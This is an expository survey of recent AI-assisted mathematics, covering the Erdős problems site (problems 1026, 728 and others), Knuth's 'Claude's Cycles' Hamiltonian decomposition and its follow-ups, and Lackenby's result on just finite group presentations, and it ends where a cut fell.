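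A high success rate does not in itself support the conjecture. If a rule paired off every square, there would be equally many even and odd squares, and the conjecture would be false. Theorems by Drisko and Glynn already prove the conjecture for *n* = 8, 10, 12 and 14, so some squares of those sizes must be left over. The tests of the final rule included no leftover squares for *n* = 10, 12 or 14. In the first experiment, the leftover squares of each size were all even or all odd, as a proof would require. But for four of the five sizes, the test set contained only one leftover square, so a mix was impossible.

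Bérczi rewrote the evolved programs as mathematical definitions and drew several conjectures from them. One is that, for even *n*, every *n* × *n* Latin square has a cycle of odd length between two rows, two columns or two symbols. The addition table modulo 8 is a counterexample. Its rows are shifted copies of one another, and all the cycles between them have length 2, 4 or 8, as do those between columns and symbols. Bérczi had suggested that a lack of odd cycles might be one reason the second experiment did worst on squares of this size. Similar tables disprove the conjecture for every power of 2 but do not settle cases such as *n* = 10 or 12.

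## Erdős problem 1026: several people and several tools in two days

In December 2025, a handful of people who had not planned to collaborate settled a question posed by Paul Erdős within 48 hours. Between them they used AlphaEvolve, chatbots, an AI theorem prover and Google Scholar. Terence Tao, who took part, recorded who or what contributed each step in his blog post *The story of Erdős problem #1026* (2025).

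They met on the website erdosproblems.com. Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of questions in more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them in early 2023 because he had trouble tracking which were solved. He thought perhaps nobody else would use the site, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In August 2025 he added a comment section, and strangers began discussing the problems there.

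### Alice's piles and Bob's share

A sequence is monotone if it never goes down or never goes up. Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that from any sequence of *k*² + 1 different numbers, one can select *k* + 1 that form a monotone sequence. In 1975 Erdős asked for the largest sum of a monotone selection from a given sequence. A computer can work this out for any particular sequence, so it was unclear what would count as an answer. On the day Bloom posted the problem in September 2025, Desmond Weisenberg proposed a precise version, which asks what share of the total a monotone selection can always reach.

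Tao describes this as a game. Alice divides her coins into *n* piles in a row. Bob chooses piles whose sizes, from left to right, never decrease or never increase, and keeps the coins in them. The number *c*(*n*) is the largest share he can guarantee himself.

Any two piles form a monotone sequence, so Bob takes everything when there are only one or two. With three, he can always take the two largest, which hold at least two thirds of the coins. Alice can hold him to about that much. If she splits 100 coins into piles of 33, 34 and 33, the sizes go up and then down, so he can take at most two piles, or 67 coins. Therefore *c*(3) = 2/3.

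Stijn Cambie extended Alice's trick to *k*² nearly equal piles, ordered so that no monotone selection contains more than *k* of them. For example, with 1,000 coins in piles of 249, 248, 252 and 251, Bob gets at most 503. This shows that *c*(*k*²) is at most 1/*k*. Wouter van Doorn pointed out that an older theorem guarantees Bob a share of about 0.71/√*n* when *n* is large. Cambie then calculated the exact values for up to nine piles and conjectured that *c*(*k*²) is exactly 1/*k*. The discussion then stopped until December.

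### Aristotle's proof and a shorter one

Aristotle is a system from the startup Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found four false exercises in Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook and produced counterexamples. Boris Alexeev was running Aristotle on one Erdős problem after another, and on 7 December it proved Cambie's conjecture without human help. Its proof restated the problem about piles as one about packing rectangles.

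Within an hour, Koishi Chan gave a much shorter proof. Suppose the piles all have different sizes. Chan replaces each pile of *x* coins with *x*² numbers very close to *x*, arranged so that the longest monotone selection among them has *x* members. Any monotone selection from the new sequence uses at most *x* of the numbers that replaced a pile of *x* coins, so its length is at most the number of coins Bob can get. The new sequence's length is the sum of the squares of the pile sizes, and by the Erdős–Szekeres theorem it has a monotone selection at least as long as the square root of that sum. For a fixed number of coins in *n* piles, the sum of squares is smallest when the piles are equal, and its square root is then the number of coins divided by √*n*. Bob can therefore always get at least 1/√*n* of the coins, which is 1/*k* when there are *k*² piles.

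AI search tools did not find this result in the literature, but a Google Scholar search showed that Tidor, Wang and Yang had published it in 2016. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists problem 1026 among the AI-assisted results that turned out to be redundant. That is fair when the number of piles is a square, but for other numbers Chan's bound is not exact. With seven piles, it guarantees Bob about 37.8% of the coins, while the best possible guarantee is 40%.

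### Sixteen fractions

Tao read the discussion the next day and realised that the problem suited AlphaEvolve. He asked it to split a million coins into *n* piles, for every *n* up to 16, so that Bob's best selection was as small as possible. The run took an hour. For ten piles, AlphaEvolve returned 99,998, 99,997, 116,305, 117,032, 116,304, 58,370, 83,179, 117,030, 92,705 and 99,080. The most Bob can get from these is 333,335 coins, almost exactly a third.

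The other scores were also very close to simple fractions, and Tao used a small online tool to identify them. From ten piles to 16, they were

1/3, 4/13, 3/10, 2/7, 3/11, 4/15, 1/4.

He could not see a pattern at first. It appeared when he stopped writing the fractions in lowest terms and tried to line up the numerators and denominators:

3/9, 4/13, 3/10, 4/14, 3/11, 4/15, 3/12.

The numerators alternate between 3 and 4. The fractions with numerator 3 have denominators 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the others have 13, 14 and 15. The values for five to nine piles follow the same pattern when written as 2/4, 3/7, 2/5, 3/8 and 2/6. Rewriting the fractions this way revealed the pattern. Cambie already had the first nine values in September, but nine were too few to show it.

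Alexeev found a compact formula for it. For every number of piles *n*, there are whole numbers *k* and *a*, with *a* between −*k* and *k*, such that *n* = *k*² + 2*a* + 1. The conjecture was that

*c*(*n*) = *k*/(*k*² + *a*).

For seven piles, *k* = 2 and *a* = 1, which gives 2/5.

He also found a rule for Alice's piles that achieves these values with only two sizes, apart from tiny differences that control the order. With seven piles and 1,000 coins, she can use 199, 99, 98, 101, 100, 202 and 201. Bob can take two large piles, or one large and two small, but never more, so his best is 403. In general the two sizes are in the ratio *a* to *a* + 1, ignoring minus signs. When *a* = 0, one pile is empty and the other *k*² are nearly equal. With ten piles, then, nine equal piles and an empty one are the best Alice can do. This construction is far simpler than AlphaEvolve's, which was less useful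 here than the score it achieved.

### Piles as squares

Alexeev's rule shows that Bob can't do better than the formula, but not that he can always do as well. Lawrence Wu found the link that led to a proof. He turned each pile into a square whose side length is the number of coins in the pile. The square's right edge is at the largest total Bob can collect with a rising selection ending at that pile, and its top edge is at the largest total for a falling selection ending there.

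For piles of 33, 34 and 33, the top right corners of the squares are at (33, 33), (67, 34) and (66, 67). The squares do not overlap, and they fit in a box whose side is Bob's best total, 67. Both facts hold for any sequence of piles. If a later pile is at least as large as an earlier one, Bob can add it to any rising selection that ends at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely to the right of the earlier square. If it is smaller, he can add it to any falling selection that ends at the earlier one, so its square lies entirely above.

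The problem now is to find the largest total side length of *n* squares that fit in a box of side 1 without overlapping. If the total is at most 2.5, for example, Bob always gets at least 1/2.5 of the coins, or 40%. Erdős had also asked about this, in what is now problem 106, and conjectured that *k*² + 1 squares have a total side length of at most *k*.

Wu ran another AI literature search, and this one found *A note on the Erdős conjecture about square packing* (Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro, 2024), which proves the conjecture for squares with sides parallel to those of the box. Wu's squares are all of this kind.

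One version of their argument takes a few lines. We enlarge the box to side *k* and suppose that it contains *k*² + 1 squares whose sides add up to more than *k*². We then lay a grid over the box with lines one unit apart, so that *k*² grid points fall inside. As the grid slides sideways, the average number of times its vertical lines cross the squares equals the total side length, so some position has at least *k*² + 1 crossings. The same is true of the horizontal lines. A square crossed by *p* vertical and *q* horizontal lines contains *pq* grid points. Both *p* and *q* are the side length rounded up or down, so they differ by at most 1, which makes *pq* at least *p* + *q* − 1. Adding this up over all the squares gives at least *k*² + 1 grid points, but the box has only *k*².

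Iwan Praton had shown in 2008 that this special case implies a general formula, and his proof also works for parallel squares. For *k*² + 2*a* + 1 squares, the maximum total is *k* + *a*/*k* when *a* lies strictly between −*k* and *k*. Its reciprocal equals the share that Tao and Alexeev had read off from the fractions. The formula leaves out only square numbers of piles, which Chan's argument covers, so this completed the proof. Erdős also allowed tilted squares in problem 106, and *Three Squares in a Rectangle* (2026) still treats that version as a conjecture.

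Chan's proof explains the square case more clearly, but the packing idea in Aristotle's proof led to the full formula. Tao traces that idea to a 1959 paper by Abraham Seidenberg, which may have been in Aristotle's training data. He thinks one or two mathematicians with simpler tools might eventually have assembled the full solution, but that it would have taken them weeks or months. The estimate is plausible because the solution combined numerical search, an old proof technique and a recent paper on a different problem.

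### Ten problems "listed as open"

Two months earlier, the site had been at the centre of a public embarrassment for OpenAI. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the problems and thought number 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

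Such papers are hard to find with ordinary searches. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Older papers don't use the site's numbering, so searching for "problem 339" doesn't help either. A mathematician normally has to guess the right search phrase, whereas GPT-5 can start from the statement of the problem.

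eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers Bloom did not know about. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

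The finds were still useful, and later work confirmed that new solutions are hard to tell from old ones. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems then listed as open on the site. They were able to grade 200 of its proposed solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were correct, but 50 of the correct ones answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems that already had a solution in the literature. The experts on the team thought that none of the other five deserved its own paper. The team spent longer searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant than checking the mathematics, and a formal proof does not help with the first two tasks. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces an argument from its training data without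 credit.

### Problem 728 and the rewriting of proofs

Problem 728 is to determine how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For example, 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, so *a* + *b* − *n* can be 2 when *n* = 6. Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers, and his intent was not obvious.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had produced and Aristotle had formalized in Lean. The forum agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and decided that the proof was only a partial solution. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to strengthen the argument, and two days after his announcement Aristotle had a formal proof of the intended version. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls #728 the first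 Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI on its own. Chan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one.

The result was a Lean file, which few people could learn much from reading. Alexeev had Aristotle simplify it. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose, which he checked by hand and partly rewrote. His version makes it clear that the proof is about carrying digits. The problem reduces to finding a number *m* for which a certain product of fractions divides the binomial coefficient "2*m* choose *m*", the number of ways to pick *m* things out of 2*m*. By a classical theorem, a prime *p* divides this coefficient as many times as there are carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, when *m* = 3 the coefficient is 20, which has two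 factors of 2, and the sum 11 + 11 in base 2 has two carries. The proof shows that some *m* has many carries in every relevant base at once, while none of the numbers just after *m* is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.

Once people could read the argument, Tao observed that it allows much larger differences than the stated theorem does. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 within a week, and forum participants noticed that both follow from modifications of the same proof. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three. When people on the forum asked the number theorist Carl Pomerance about it, he replied that he could get a similar result by modifying one of his earlier papers, and he soon wrote it up. The AI proof was therefore close to known methods, although nobody seems to have applied them to this question before.

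Tao wrote on Mastodon that he found the ability to write and rewrite expositions quickly with AI "more interesting than the solution itself". Producing even one readable paper usually takes so long that mathematicians avoid major rewrites. With a formal proof to check against, they can now have several versions for different readers. Tao still prefers that people write the essential parts of the main paper.

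Mathematicians may also need to translate a Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out what the argument is. While preparing *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the mathematicians noticed that one step in ChatGPT's draft was wrong because it relied on a rule that was supposed to give different outputs for different inputs but did not. This confused them, because Aristotle had already finished a formal proof. When they translated that proof, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that works, and they used the new rule in the paper.

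Tao noticed that in the solutions up to January 2026, the more an AI system did alone, the easier or less original the result tended to be. The moderately complicated and novel solutions came from exchanges between people and AI tools, as with problem 1026.

### Hobbyists, unread papers and a benchmark

The comment section had helped amateurs before AI did much of the mathematics. Van Doorn works for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. In November 2025 he posted progress on problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Tao, commenting on the post, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the site had changed his life.

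Most of the new results in the following months came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available chatbots, which surprised Bloom. A student named Grayzel reports choosing problem 659 partly because there was no sign that anyone had seriously tried it. The problem is to find a set of points with few different distances between them, in which any four points still determine at least three distances. Gemini immediately suggested a grid stretched by a factor of √2 in one direction, which therefore contains no squares. Grayzel didn't trust the answer, spent hours checking the proof line by line, and then went through it with a professor. Aletheia had also found a solution, and one turned out to be in the literature already.

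Price studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing, and says he cannot verify the solutions he gets. He usually gives each solution to a fresh chatbot for criticism and repeats this until one seems correct. Barreto helps him find mathematicians to check the results. GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, from a single prompt. Experts rated this solution above the earlier ones because prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the problem and the method seemed new, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Price and Barreto published the solution with Tao and others.

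Other users skip the human check. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read it". Tao describes the wider change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs are no longer generated, verified and digested at the same pace.

Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tao has stepped away from the community to get his own work done.

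Bloom wants the site itself to stay free of AI features. When somebody in the Lean community's chat thread *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (2025) suggested adding some, he replied that he wanted to "keep one small corner human" and that users could choose their own tools. He nevertheless co-authored *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents an AI benchmark based on some of the problems and warns that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work. Epoch AI (2026) reports that all 68 problems in the benchmark were open in August 2026 and that 17 had been solved by 29 October.

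Van Doorn says that AI systems are now clearly better at mathematics than he is and deserve most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He still analyses, simplifies and generalises their arguments, and he says the resulting proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. He used to work alone, but now people write to ask whether he wants to think about an idea with them.

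## Knuth's Hamiltonian cycles: from a working program to a theorem

In early 2026 Donald Knuth of Stanford University was drafting a chapter on cycles in graphs for *The Art of Computer Programming*, his multi-volume work on algorithms. He had spent several weeks on a problem that arose from the chapter when his friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic LLM that was then three weeks old. About an hour later Claude had written a program that seemed to solve the problem for every odd size. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) recounts this, proves that the program is correct, and counts the other rules of the same kind. He dated the note 28 February and revised it several times as other people sent him results. On his *Recent News* page, he announced it as the first time that AI "greatly surprised" him.

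### Three cycles on a wrapped grid

The vertices of the graph are triples *ijk* whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arcs, or one-way links, leave each vertex, one for each coordinate, and each arc leads to the vertex where that coordinate is 1 higher. Knuth calls this bumping a coordinate. The grid wraps around, so bumping *m* − 1 gives 0. A Hamiltonian cycle follows arcs through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. The problem is to split all the arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles, for every *m* greater than 2. When *m* = 3, the 81 arcs must form three cycles that each visit all 27 vertices.

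Each of the three cycles has to change direction at some vertices, because a path that only bumps *i* returns to its start after *m* steps. The obvious split, in which one cycle always bumps *i*, another always bumps *j* and the last always bumps *k*, would therefore give *m*² short loops in place of each long cycle. Whenever one cycle changes direction, another has to take over the arc it gave up.

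Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that there is no solution for *m* = 2. Knuth had found one for *m* = 3, and Stappers had found others for every *m* from 4 to 16. These solutions made it very likely that one exists for every *m* > 2, but did not give a general rule.

### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words. Claude restated it as choosing, at each vertex, which cycle increments which coordinate, with six possibilities per vertex. It first tried simple linear and quadratic formulas for the choice, but none worked. It then tried an exhaustive search for *m* = 3, which was too slow because there were 6²⁷ (about 10²¹) combinations.

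In its third exploration, Claude turned to the two-dimensional version and found what it called a serpentine pattern. On a 3 × 3 grid, the pattern is to bump the first coordinate twice, then the second once, and repeat:

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00.

The arcs left over form a second Hamiltonian cycle, so this solves the two-dimensional problem for *m* = 3. The pattern also has a three-dimensional version, which Knuth recognised as a classical sequence from an earlier volume of his book. This version is a Hamiltonian cycle, but Claude could not split the remaining arcs into two more such cycles.

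The idea that eventually worked came in exploration 15. Every arc raises *i* + *j* + *k* by 1, so Claude sorted the vertices into *m* layers according to *s*, the remainder of *i* + *j* + *k* on division by *m*. Every arc then leads from one layer to the next, so every cycle repeatedly passes through the layers in order. With this structure, an exhaustive search for *m* = 3 found a solution in a tenth of a second.

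Claude also used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a candidate and accepts fewer of the changes that make it worse as the search runs. This produced solutions for particular sizes but no pattern. After exploration 25, Claude wrote "Need pure math," concluding that annealing could not give a general construction.

Claude came close to a solution in exploration 27, when it took the three-dimensional serpentine and made two more cycles by rotating the coordinates. All three were Hamiltonian for every *m* from 3 to 9, but they used some of the same arcs at 3(*m* − 1) vertices. For *m* = 9 that is only 24 of 729 vertices, all in a single layer. Claude could not resolve these conflicts, and in exploration 29 it proved that many plausible ways of resolving them could not work.

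In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that annealing had produced ten explorations earlier and found that the choice at each vertex depended on the layer and just one coordinate, which was *j* in layer 0 and *i* in layers 1 and 2. In exploration 31, it turned this into a short Python program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Claude found the pattern in its own earlier results, whereas in the cap set work people had to read FunSearch's output to find the pattern that mattered.

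Stappers then tested the program for every odd *m* up to 101, where the graph has more than a million vertices, and it worked every time. During the session he had mainly kept Claude's work organized. He had told Claude to record each exploration in a file before starting the next, and had to remind it after every two or three programs. He also restarted it when it stopped on random errors, which lost some of the search results. Knuth mentions no mathematical hints from Stappers in this session, whereas other mathematicians have steered agents much more closely. The written record may well have helped, since the decisive step was a return to an earlier result.

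### The rule and its first steps

Knuth simplified the program. If the cycles are called A, B and C, the whole rule fits in six lines:

| Layer *s* | Condition | A bumps | B bumps | C bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *j* = *m* − 1 | *i* | *j* | *k* |
| 0 | any other *j* | *k* | *j* | *i* |
| 1 to *m* − 2 | *i* = *m* − 1 | *k* | *i* | *j* |
| 1 to *m* − 2 | any other *i* | *j* | *i* | *k* |
| *m* − 1 | *i* = 0 | *k* | *j* | *i* |
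| *m* − 1 | any other *i* | *j* | *k* | *i* |

Each line contains *i*, *j* and *k* once, so the three cycles share no arcs and together use every arc. It remains to prove that each cycle visits every vertex before returning to its start.

For *m* = 3, cycle A begins

022 → 002 → 000 → 001 → 011 → 012 → 010 → 020 → 021 → 121.

At 022 the coordinates add up to 4, so *s* = 1. Since *i* is not 2, A bumps *j*, which wraps around from 2 to 0. At 002, *s* = 2 and *i* = 0, so A bumps *k* and reaches 000. There *s* = 0 and *j* is not 2, so A bumps *k* again. By the time A reaches 021, it has visited all nine vertices with *i* = 0. There *s* = 0 and *j* = 2, so A bumps *i* and starts on the vertices with *i* = 1.

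### Knuth's proof for odd *m*

The trace suggests how the proof goes. Cycle A bumps *i* only in layer 0 and only when *j* = *m* − 1. Knuth therefore has to show that A visits all *m*² vertices with a given value of *i* before moving to the next value.

When *i* changes to 0, A is always at the vertex (0, *m* − 1, 2). From there, it is enough to follow A's visits to layer 0, which occur once every *m* steps. Between visits, A bumps *k* once, then *j* *m* − 2 times, then *k* once more. Because the grid wraps around, adding *m* − 2 is the same as subtracting 2, so *k* goes up by 2 and *j* goes down by 2. The first visit has *k* = 3, and A leaves the vertices with *i* = 0 when *k* = 1, because *j* is then *m* − 1.

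If *m* is odd, steps of 2 reach 1 only after all the other values. For *m* = 5, *k* goes through 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1. If *m* is even, the steps reach only the odd values. For *m* = 4, these are 3 and 1, so A bumps *i* after visiting only eight of the 16 vertices with *i* = 0. It never reaches the other eight, because whenever *i* becomes 0 again, A is back at (0, 3, 2) and repeats the same path.

Cycle A requires *m* to be odd only when *i* = 0. When *i* is between 1 and *m* − 2, A bumps *k* once and *j* the other *m* − 1 times, so *j* goes down by 1 between successive visits to layer 0. When *i* = *m* − 1, *j* goes up by 1. In both cases *j* moves in steps of 1, so it reaches every value whether *m* is odd or even. The proofs for B and C, in an appendix to the note, also involve steps of 2.

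Kim Morrison of the Lean community had put a formal version of Knuth's proof online by 4 March.

### From one example to 760

Claude's rule depends only on whether a coordinate or layer is 0, *m* − 1 or in between. When *m* = 3, the only value in between is 1, so this smallest case determines the whole rule. Knuth used this to define when a Hamiltonian cycle for *m* = 3 is generalisable.

To find the next step from a vertex of a larger grid, he takes *i*, *j* and the layer *s*, keeps any 0, replaces *m* − 1 with 2, and replaces anything in between with 1. The three new numbers identify a vertex of the 3 × 3 × 3 grid, and the large cycle bumps the same coordinate that the small cycle bumps there. For example, when *m* = 5, the vertex 301 is in layer 4. Its *i* becomes 1, its *j* stays 0 and its layer becomes 2, which identifies the small vertex 101. Cycle A goes from 101 to 111, so the large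 cycle goes from 301 to 311. The small cycle is generalisable if this procedure gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd *m*.

Many cycles fail this test. The first one in dictionary order gives a cycle of length 75 for *m* = 5 instead of the required 125. Knuth counted 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for *m* = 3, of which 1,012 work for *m* = 5 and 996 also work for *m* = 7. He states that those 996 work for every odd *m*, but doesn't give the argument in the note.

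Knuth then proved that a rule of Claude's type solves the problem for every odd *m* exactly when its three cycles for *m* = 3 are all generalisable. The proof of the main direction, that generalisable small cycles are sufficient, takes only a few lines. If the small cycles are generalisable, each large cycle visits every vertex. The large cycles never share an arc, because at each vertex they copy three small cycles that leave the corresponding small vertex by different arcs.

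This reduces a question about infinitely many sizes to a finite search. Of the 4,554 solutions for *m* = 3, 760 use only generalisable cycles, so there are exactly 760 rules of Claude's type. About one in six solutions therefore contains a rule for all odd sizes, but nobody had known how to extract it. Stappers's earlier solutions for 13 sizes had not led to a rule, but Knuth's analysis of one rule he could read led to all 760.

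Knuth also wondered whether Claude had found the nicest of them. He looked at several others and saw none that he liked better.

### A simpler rule, with the difficulty in one cycle

A correspondent who uses the name Exocija sent Knuth a simpler rule that Knuth had missed, although it was number 369 on Knuth's list of 760. Exocija had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth posted the write-up, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, on his website.

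This rule depends only on *s* and *j*. In layers 1 to *m* − 2, A bumps *i*, B bumps *j* and C bumps *k*, as in the obvious split. In layer 0, A bumps *i*, B bumps *k* and C bumps *j*, except that A and B swap when *j* = *m* − 1. In layer *m* − 1, A bumps *j*, B bumps *k* and C bumps *i*, except that B and C swap when *j* = 0.

The proof again uses only the visits to layer 0. For cycle A, *j* and the sum *i* + *j* behave like the two digits of a counter. From one visit to the next, *j* goes up by 1, and *i* + *j* stays the same except when *j* wraps around to 0, when *i* + *j* goes down by 1. The counter runs through all *m*² combinations before it repeats, so A visits every vertex. The same argument works for C, with *i* − *j* in place of *i* + *j*. Neither argument requires *m* to be odd.

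Cycle B does need *m* to be odd, for two reasons. From one visit to the next, *j* goes down by 2, so it takes every value only if *m* is odd. After *m* visits, *j* is back where it started and *i* has gone up by 2, so *i* also takes every value only if *m* is odd. Under Claude's rule, all three cycles depend on *m* being odd. Under the simpler rule, only cycle B breaks up when *m* is even, and the other two remain Hamiltonian.

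### Why the odd rule has no even version

In exploration 24, Claude had found separate solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8, but no general rule. After the success with odd *m*, Stappers asked it to continue with even *m*. It got stuck, and eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped. A few days later he let it work on the problem for about four more hours. The final program modeled part of a solution on the rule for odd *m* and searched for the rest. After Stappers suggested a constraint solver from Google's OR-Tools, the program began to find solutions within seconds, but each one again worked for only a single value of *m*.

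That month, Sanghyun Park of Yonsei University proved a theorem that helps explain the difficulty. In *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, Park (2026) treats each cycle's rule as a permutation that moves every vertex to the next one on the cycle. Like a row of a Latin square, a permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to undo. A single loop through an even number of vertices is an odd permutation, so when *m* is even, a solution consists of three odd permutations.

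In the obvious split, each of the three permutations consists of *m*² loops of length *m*. If *m* is even, each loop is an odd permutation, but there is an even number of them, so all three permutations are even. Two of the permutations can then exchange arcs at a set of vertices, provided that each still has one arc into and one arc out of every vertex. Park proved that such an exchange changes the parity of both permutations or of neither. The number of odd permutations therefore stays even, so no series of exchanges can lead to a solution, in which all three are odd.

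When *m* is odd, this obstacle does not exist, and Park reaches a solution with five exchanges. For even *m*, the same exchanges produce two Hamiltonian cycles, but the third permutation splits into *m* + 2 cycles.

For even *m*, Park's theorem also rules out the pattern Claude noticed in exploration 30, in which the choice in each layer depends on a single coordinate. If the choice in some layer depends only on *i*, then one cycle must bump *i* throughout the layer, since otherwise two of its arcs would lead to the same vertex. The other two cycles can only trade *j* and *k* for certain values of *i*, which is an exchange of Park's kind. The same argument applies when the choice depends only on *j* or only on *k*. Claude's last program started from a construction similar to the odd case, which may be one reason it made so little progress.

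### A rule and a proof for even *m*

On 4 March Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, wrote that he had a program for even *m* from 8 upwards. GPT-5.3-codex, an OpenAI model for programming, had generated it. Ho had tested it for every even *m* up to 200 and for some larger values up to 2,000, at which the graph has 8 billion vertices. He thought a proof by hand would be much harder than in the odd case, because the pattern was far more complex.

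Ho then asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works and to explain why. The result was a 14-page paper, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which names GPT-5.4 Pro as its author. Ho told Knuth that he had not needed to edit it, and Knuth calls it "apparently flawless".

The rule agrees with the obvious split in all layers but the last two. In layer *m* − 1, the choice depends only on whether *i* is *m*/2 − 1, *m*/2 or something else. In layer *m* − 2, it depends on both *i* and *j*, through a table of cases. These two layers join what would otherwise be separate loops into each full cycle.

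This is easiest to see in cycle B. The proof arranges the *m*² vertices of layer 0 in *m* rows. B goes through each row from beginning to end before moving up to the next, except in four rows near the middle, where it visits every vertex but in an irregular order. Cycles A and C are harder because they go through the rows in three separate strands. The proof follows these strands as they change places from row to row and shows that they join into one cycle. It explains what the table of cases achieves but gives no reason to expect that particular table.

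Better rules for even *m* soon followed. Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had GPT and Claude agents work together and share data, found one that Knuth describes as elegant and considerably simpler than Ho's. Park independently proved that solutions exist for every *m* ≥ 3 and formalised the proof in Lean. Park's rule for even *m* changes only the three lowest layers of the obvious split, but its details depend on the remainder when *m* is divided by 6, and *m* = 4 needs a separate solution.

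Knuth ended his note by asking readers not to send him more thoughts on the subject, because he had to get back to his book.

### Any number of dimensions

Six months later, Park (2026) proved a general theorem that includes the three-dimensional problem as one case. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* shows that in *d* dimensions the arcs split into *d* Hamiltonian cycles, for every *d* ≥ 2 and *m* ≥ 3. Park chose the direction and the proof strategy, while AI systems, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, contributed extensively to the proofs, the Lean code and the writing.

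For odd *m*, the proof starts in one dimension instead of building on a three-dimensional rule such as Claude's. The first graph is a loop of *m* vertices with *d* parallel arcs from each vertex to the next, and these arcs form *d* cycles. Park then splits the arcs of one direction into two directions, which adds a dimension, and repeats this until all *d* directions are separate. At each split, every cycle switches some of its steps to the new direction. A cycle stays in one piece if the number of steps switched on one trip around it has no common factor with *m*.

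Park can always make the switches so that this number is 1 or 2 more or less than a multiple of *m*. Such a number never has a common factor with an odd *m*, and the proof for odd *m* takes about two pages. For even *m*, a difference of 2 would split the cycle, as the steps of 2 do in Claude's rule, so the number of switched steps must be odd for every cycle. Most of the paper deals with arranging that. If *m* is even and *d* is odd and at least 7, Park also needs a specially built three-dimensional solution. One of the *d* cycles stays in two pieces until all the directions are separate. An exchange of arcs among three cycles, taken from the three-dimensional solution, then joins the pieces.

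## Working in dialogue with an AI agent: group theory and Latin squares

When Filip Stappers ran the sessions on Knuth's cycles, he mostly kept Claude's notes in order and left the mathematics to Claude. Marc Lackenby of Oxford, who had worked on the 2021 knot project, gave an AI system an open problem in group theory and had to supply part of the proof himself. He and the system's developers have both described what happened, so we know fairly well who contributed what.

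### Presentations with no relation to spare

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the eight rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. A presentation describes a group by a few generators, which produce all the other elements, and a list of relations, which are equations between them. For the square, the generators can be a quarter turn σ and a reflection τ, with the relations

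σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1, τ⁻¹στ = σ³,

where 1 is the operation that does nothing.

A presentation of a finite group is *just finite* if dropping any one of its relations leaves an infinite group. The presentation above fails this test. Without the first relation, the other two still imply that σ⁸ = 1, and the group has only 16 elements. Replacing the last relation with τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹, which is equivalent when σ⁴ = 1, makes the presentation just finite. Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory, asks whether every finite group has a just finite presentation. Lackenby (2026) proves that every finite group does in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*.

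### The strategy in a rejected proof

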